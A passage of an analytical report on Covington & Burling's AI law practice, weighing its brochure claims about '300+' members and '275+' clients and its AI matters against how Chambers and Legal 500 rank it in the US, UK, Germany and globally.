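Two of the 33 matters directly concern rules for advanced models. In one, the firm advised on the general-purpose model question, although the safety duties would apply only if the client's model was large enough to pose systemic risk. In the other, it advised "upstream AI model developers" on managing the risks when their customers use general-purpose models for high-risk purposes.

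The second is closer to safety work. A developer may sell access to a model that a customer then uses to screen job applicants. The developer has to decide whether its terms should forbid this, what it must tell the customer about the model's limits, and what to do if the customer breaks the terms. Covington also advertises advice on "best practices and risk mitigation" for AI tools, "including foundation models". Lawyers use "risk" for a client's exposure to lawsuits and fines as well as for danger to the public, and Covington doesn't specify in the brochure which it means.

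A few other entries relate indirectly to safety, such as advice on product liability, which gives developers a reason to prevent harm, and one client's question about bias in its AI systems. But no entry mentions testing a model for dangerous abilities or keeping it under human control. Nearly all the rest is ordinary commercial law applied to a new product: contracts, copyright, privacy, competition and acquisitions. Chambers also reports similar work on a template licence for ByteDance/TikTok, which the brochure doesn't identify.

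### "300+" members and "275+" clients

Covington claims "300+" AI Group members and "275+" AI clients. It defines neither term, and no outside source appears to have checked the figures.

Three hundred members would be about 23 percent of the firm's roughly 1,300 lawyers, or about 25 percent of the 1,210 lawyers reported for 2024 in *Covington & Burling*, a copy of the firm's Wikipedia article. The share would be lower if some members are not lawyers, which is possible because the brochure refers only to "members". In 2019 the share was about 4 percent.

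Some of this growth must be real, since there is far more AI law now than in 2019. But it is unlikely that nearly a quarter of a large firm works mainly on AI, when even Lindsey Tonsager did not in 2019. "Member" probably means anyone who has done some AI work or asked to join. If the average member spent a tenth of their time on AI, which is only a guess, the group would be equivalent to about 30 full-time lawyers.

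The ChatGPT case suggests that membership extends well beyond the 32 core members. Covington says Isaac Chaput and Ashley Simonsen led the team, which also included Cahoy and Emily Henn. Of the four, only Chaput and Cahoy are on the core list.

The client figure is even vaguer. It has no dates, so it could cover one year or everyone the firm has advised since 2017. It might include a company that asked a single question about a chatbot, or one like the data aggregator, whose listed matter doesn't mention AI. There are also fewer clients than members, which would be strange if the members were full-time specialists but makes sense if most are lawyers in other fields who occasionally get a question about AI.

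## How legal directories rank the practice

Legal directories, which rank law firms and lawyers by field and country, are the main outside check on what firms write about themselves. Companies use them to shortlist lawyers, and firms quote them in their marketing. Two of the largest, Chambers and Legal 500, now have separate rankings for AI. Covington has a solid but not leading place in the Chambers AI ranking for the United States, and no AI ranking for it elsewhere has been found.

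### How Chambers makes a ranking

A Chambers ranking usually starts with a submission from the firm. For each field, the firm describes its team, nominates individual lawyers, lists work from the past 12 months and names referees, who can be clients or anyone else who knows its recent work. According to Chambers' *Methodology*, researchers review the submission and interview some of the referees. They also consider client satisfaction scores, the opinions of other lawyers and the firm's reputation in the market. The criteria are legal ability, client service, team strength, commercial awareness, diligence and value for money. The researchers and their directors then meet to decide the rankings, which can have up to six bands.

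Submissions are free and optional. Chambers writes in guidance for its UK guide that it has ranked firms that sent no documents or references, and that client feedback and evidence of high-quality work matter most.

This process can show whether a firm has done substantial recent work, whether some of its clients are happy and whether competitors take it seriously. It is less likely to find unhappy clients, because the firm picks the referees. Chambers keeps its interviewees anonymous, which helps them speak freely but prevents outsiders from checking what they said.

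The volume of work also limits the depth of the research. Chambers receives 62,000 submissions a year, and its 330 researchers conduct more than 350,000 interviews and surveys. That is about 190 submissions and more than 1,000 interviews or surveys per researcher, which means many of the interviews and surveys must be brief.

A directory cannot easily tell whether legal advice was correct, since most advice never reaches a court. Nothing in the published method suggests that Chambers would audit figures like Covington's "300+" AI Group members or "275+" AI clients. Chambers' *How law firm rankings are decided* (2026) describes rankings as "editorial judgments informed by evidence" and advises clients to use them as a starting point.

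In Chambers' *Practice Area Definitions*, the US category for AI covers lawsuits as well as advice and governance for the use of AI, including privacy, copyright, compliance and responsible-use policies. Government relations is a separate category, so Covington's work on AI bills, one of the things it advertises most, may count for little in its AI ranking.

### Band 2 in the United States

Chambers published its first nationwide US table for AI in 2025, ranking 21 firms in two bands. Cooley, Gibson Dunn, Latham & Watkins, Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini were in Band 1. Covington was one of the 16 firms in Band 2.

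Starting an AI practice early seems to have had little effect on a firm's ranking. K&L Gates, which started its practice before Covington, was not in the table, and neither was Jones Day. Gibson Dunn, which started after Covington, was in Band 1.

Covington almost certainly kept its Band 2 place for AI in the 2026 Chambers guide. The guide came out in early June, and Arnold & Porter (2026) listed AI among its rankings in it on 4 June. On 9 June the Chambers page for Covington's AI practice showed Band 2 but gave no edition year. Chambers had evidently updated its pages by then, because that day it showed Paul, Weiss in Band 1, up from Band 2 in 2025, and Arnold & Porter, which was not in the 2025 table, in Band 3.

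Morrison Foerster reports that seven firms are in Band 1 for 2026, up from five, and there is now a third band. Covington remains in Band 2, which was the bottom band in 2025 and is now the middle one. At least one firm that was level with it in 2025, Paul, Weiss, has moved up to Band 1.

Chambers describes Covington's AI practice as "adept" and "particularly strong in advising across litigation, regulatory and transactional matters", and says the firm represents both developers and deployers of AI in industries such as technology and financial services. This broadly supports the brochure's account, but it covers almost every kind of work that a large law firm does and gives little idea of what Covington does better than its rivals. Chambers used the same wording in both years. It also left its description of Paul, Weiss unchanged when that firm rose a band, so these summaries are a poor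 guide to why a firm has its rank.

Chambers names Yaron Dori as the practice's leader, while Covington's brochure lists him as one of five. Chambers may only have wanted one name. It uses law firms' submissions as a source of facts, so the name probably came from Covington and is weak evidence that Dori outranks the other four.

### The ByteDance/TikTok agreement

Covington's AI page at Chambers lists only one piece of work, for ByteDance/TikTok. Covington drafted a template agreement for licensing generative AI models from other companies and negotiated with several suppliers of AI video models.

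A template like this lets a large buyer send every supplier the same draft instead of starting afresh with each one. The lawyers then negotiate the changes each supplier asks for. Chambers does not give the template's terms, but they probably cover many of the same issues as the hypothetical airline's contract, as well as who owns the generated videos.

The matter is useful evidence because it names a client and describes a specific task, which few entries in the brochure do. It also fits the brochure's claim that Covington writes standard AI contracts. ByteDance, though a technology company, was a customer for other companies' models here, so Covington was acting for a deployer.

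However, a single matter is weak evidence of a firm's rank. Chambers ranks Arnold & Porter a band below Covington but lists a more prominent assignment for it than a template contract. The firm defended Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, against claims that it infringed copyright by training on the plaintiffs' works. For Paul, Weiss, which is in Band 1, Chambers lists general advice on AI compliance and regulation to the investment company Apollo.

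### No ranked AI lawyers

Chambers also ranks individual lawyers for AI, and Covington does less well there. The 2026 US tables for corporate and commercial AI work and for AI and intellectual property each list six lawyers, none of them from Covington. Katherine Forrest of Paul, Weiss holds a Band 1 ranking for AI outside these two tables, so there is at least one more. Covington probably has nobody in that one either, since its AI page lists no ranked lawyers, while the page for Paul, Weiss lists two.

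Chambers ranks 226 individuals at Covington overall. The absence of Covington lawyers from these tables may be partly due to the kind of work Chambers rewards in them. It describes all six lawyers in the intellectual property table as litigators, mostly in copyright cases against AI companies, whereas the only lawsuit in Covington's brochure was mainly about privacy. In the corporate table, Chambers favours lawyers who negotiate large technology deals, while Dori's background is in regulation. Another possible reason is that Covington nominated nobody, since firms choose whether to put forward a department, individual lawyers or both.

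The AI Group's leaders are ranked in their older fields. Chambers' *Yaron Dori*, a profile from the 2026 US guide, lists Dori in Band 2 for telecoms, broadcasting and satellite work in the District of Columbia, and in no other table. It praises his work before the Federal Communications Commission and mentions state privacy rules and investigations, but not AI.

Chambers ranks Moritz Hüsch in Germany. In January 2026 it placed him in Band 3 for data protection and Band 4 for information technology, and by April it had moved him up to Band 3 for information technology. Its commentary calls him co-chair of the firm's AI practice group, but it closely follows the biography he supplied, so it does not independently confirm his AI work.

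This fits the leaders' biographies, and it may not be a weakness for a client whose AI problem is really about privacy or telecoms. But the twelve lawyers named in these two tables all work at other firms, which could matter to a company looking for a lawyer with an individual reputation in AI law.

### Lists outside the United States

The Chambers Global guide includes a "Spotlight" list of global market leaders in AI. Chambers does not divide Spotlight lists into bands and treats everyone on them as equal. The 2026 edition lists eleven firms and does not include Covington.

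Covington's absence from the Chambers list is weak evidence against its description of its AI team as "global". Chambers says the list rests on "preliminary research" and invites firms to send submissions for the next edition, so Covington may not have had a chance to make its case. Cooley, Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini, all in Band 1 of the 2025 US table, are also missing. The descriptions emphasise the number of countries where a firm has lawyers, which helps firms like Dentons and Baker McKenzie. Elsewhere, Chambers ranks Covington in Band 3 for technology, media and telecoms across several jurisdictions, where it mentions the firm's "in-depth knowledge" of AI, blockchain and fintech.

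Chambers UK's AI table, first published in November 2025, is even more tentative. It lists seven lawyers, none of them from Covington. The editors chose lawyers the guide already ranked in fields such as intellectual property, and concentrated on those who work directly with leading AI models. They did not plan to accept submissions for the next edition either, and wrote that AI might not be the main work of even the lawyers they had picked. Readers can infer very little about Lisa Peets or her London colleagues from Covington's absence from such a short list.

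Legal 500 does rank Covington in London, but for technology in general. Like Chambers, it relies on submissions and on feedback from clients and other lawyers, according to its *Research Methodology*. The entry names Peets and Daniel Pavin as team leaders and lists AstraZeneca and Microsoft as key clients. Its examples of work are the creation of Evinova, AstraZeneca's health technology division, and contracts for important technology platforms at the telecoms company MTN. The published entry, which is abbreviated, does not mention AI.

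Legal 500 has a separate AI table for London, with five tiers. In April 2025, Covington was not in the first, second, fourth or fifth tier, and no evidence has been found that it was in the third. The firms near the top had AI developers among their clients. Legal 500's *Artificial intelligence in London* lists Anthropic and Stability AI as clients of Bird & Bird, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind as clients of Bristows. These results are now out of date. Legal 500's *United Kingdom 2027* (2026) announced a new edition on 30 September 2026, in which Covington could have entered the table.

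The German results are harder to dismiss because two directories omit Covington. Chambers Germany's 2026 Spotlight list for AI has thirteen firms, and Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence in Germany* describes sixteen, from large international firms to Aitava, a small technology firm in Munich. None of the six leading partners that Legal 500 names for AI in Germany works at Covington.

Covington's small presence in Germany is the most likely reason. Hüsch is the only core member of the AI team in Germany, and Chambers ranks just one Covington department and four individuals there. Legal 500 covers the German team under information technology and digitalisation, with Hüsch and Lars Lensdorf as its leaders.

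A law firm that works closely with a technology company in one country may not get all of that company's AI work in another. Microsoft is a key client of Covington's London technology team, and Covington defended it in the ChatGPT privacy case in California. In Germany, however, Legal 500 lists Microsoft as an AI client of Eversheds Sutherland and Noerr. Eversheds advised it on contracts, licensing and regulation for its AI products.

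### How Covington presents its honours

The 2026 brochure lists two honours near the front. The first reads "Chambers USA, Artificial Intelligence", with the year 2025 and no band. It refers to a Band 2 ranking that Covington shared with fifteen other firms. The entry is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the table could take it for an award or a first place.

Leaving out the band is probably ordinary marketing. Morrison Foerster, which is in Band 1, displays its band prominently. Arnold & Porter marks the Band 1 results in its list of 2026 rankings with an asterisk and leaves the rest, including AI, unmarked. Someone used to reading these lists would guess that a firm that doesn't mention its band is not in Band 1.

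The second honour is Law360's Technology Group of the Year, which Covington won for 2019 to 2021 and again for 2023. Law360, a legal news service, gives this award to several firms each year for technology work of all kinds. Arnold (2026), in *Technology Group Of The Year*, reported that Sullivan & Cromwell was among the 2025 winners as lead adviser on the $113 billion merger of Elon Musk's companies xAI and X. That deal involved an AI company, but merger work is mainly corporate law. Covington's awards therefore show that it had a strong technology practice in those years, but not how much of the work concerned AI. Three of the four awards also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when generative AI was a small part of any law firm's work.

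Covington's web page of honours lists Law360 awards for 17 practice groups, from banking to sports and betting, but no honour specifically for AI. The page also lists Global Data Review's ranking of the firm among the top five in the world for data privacy in 2023 and 2024, which may be more relevant to AI clients than the Law360 award. The AI brochure leaves that ranking out, although several of its listed matters are about the use of personal data to train AI.
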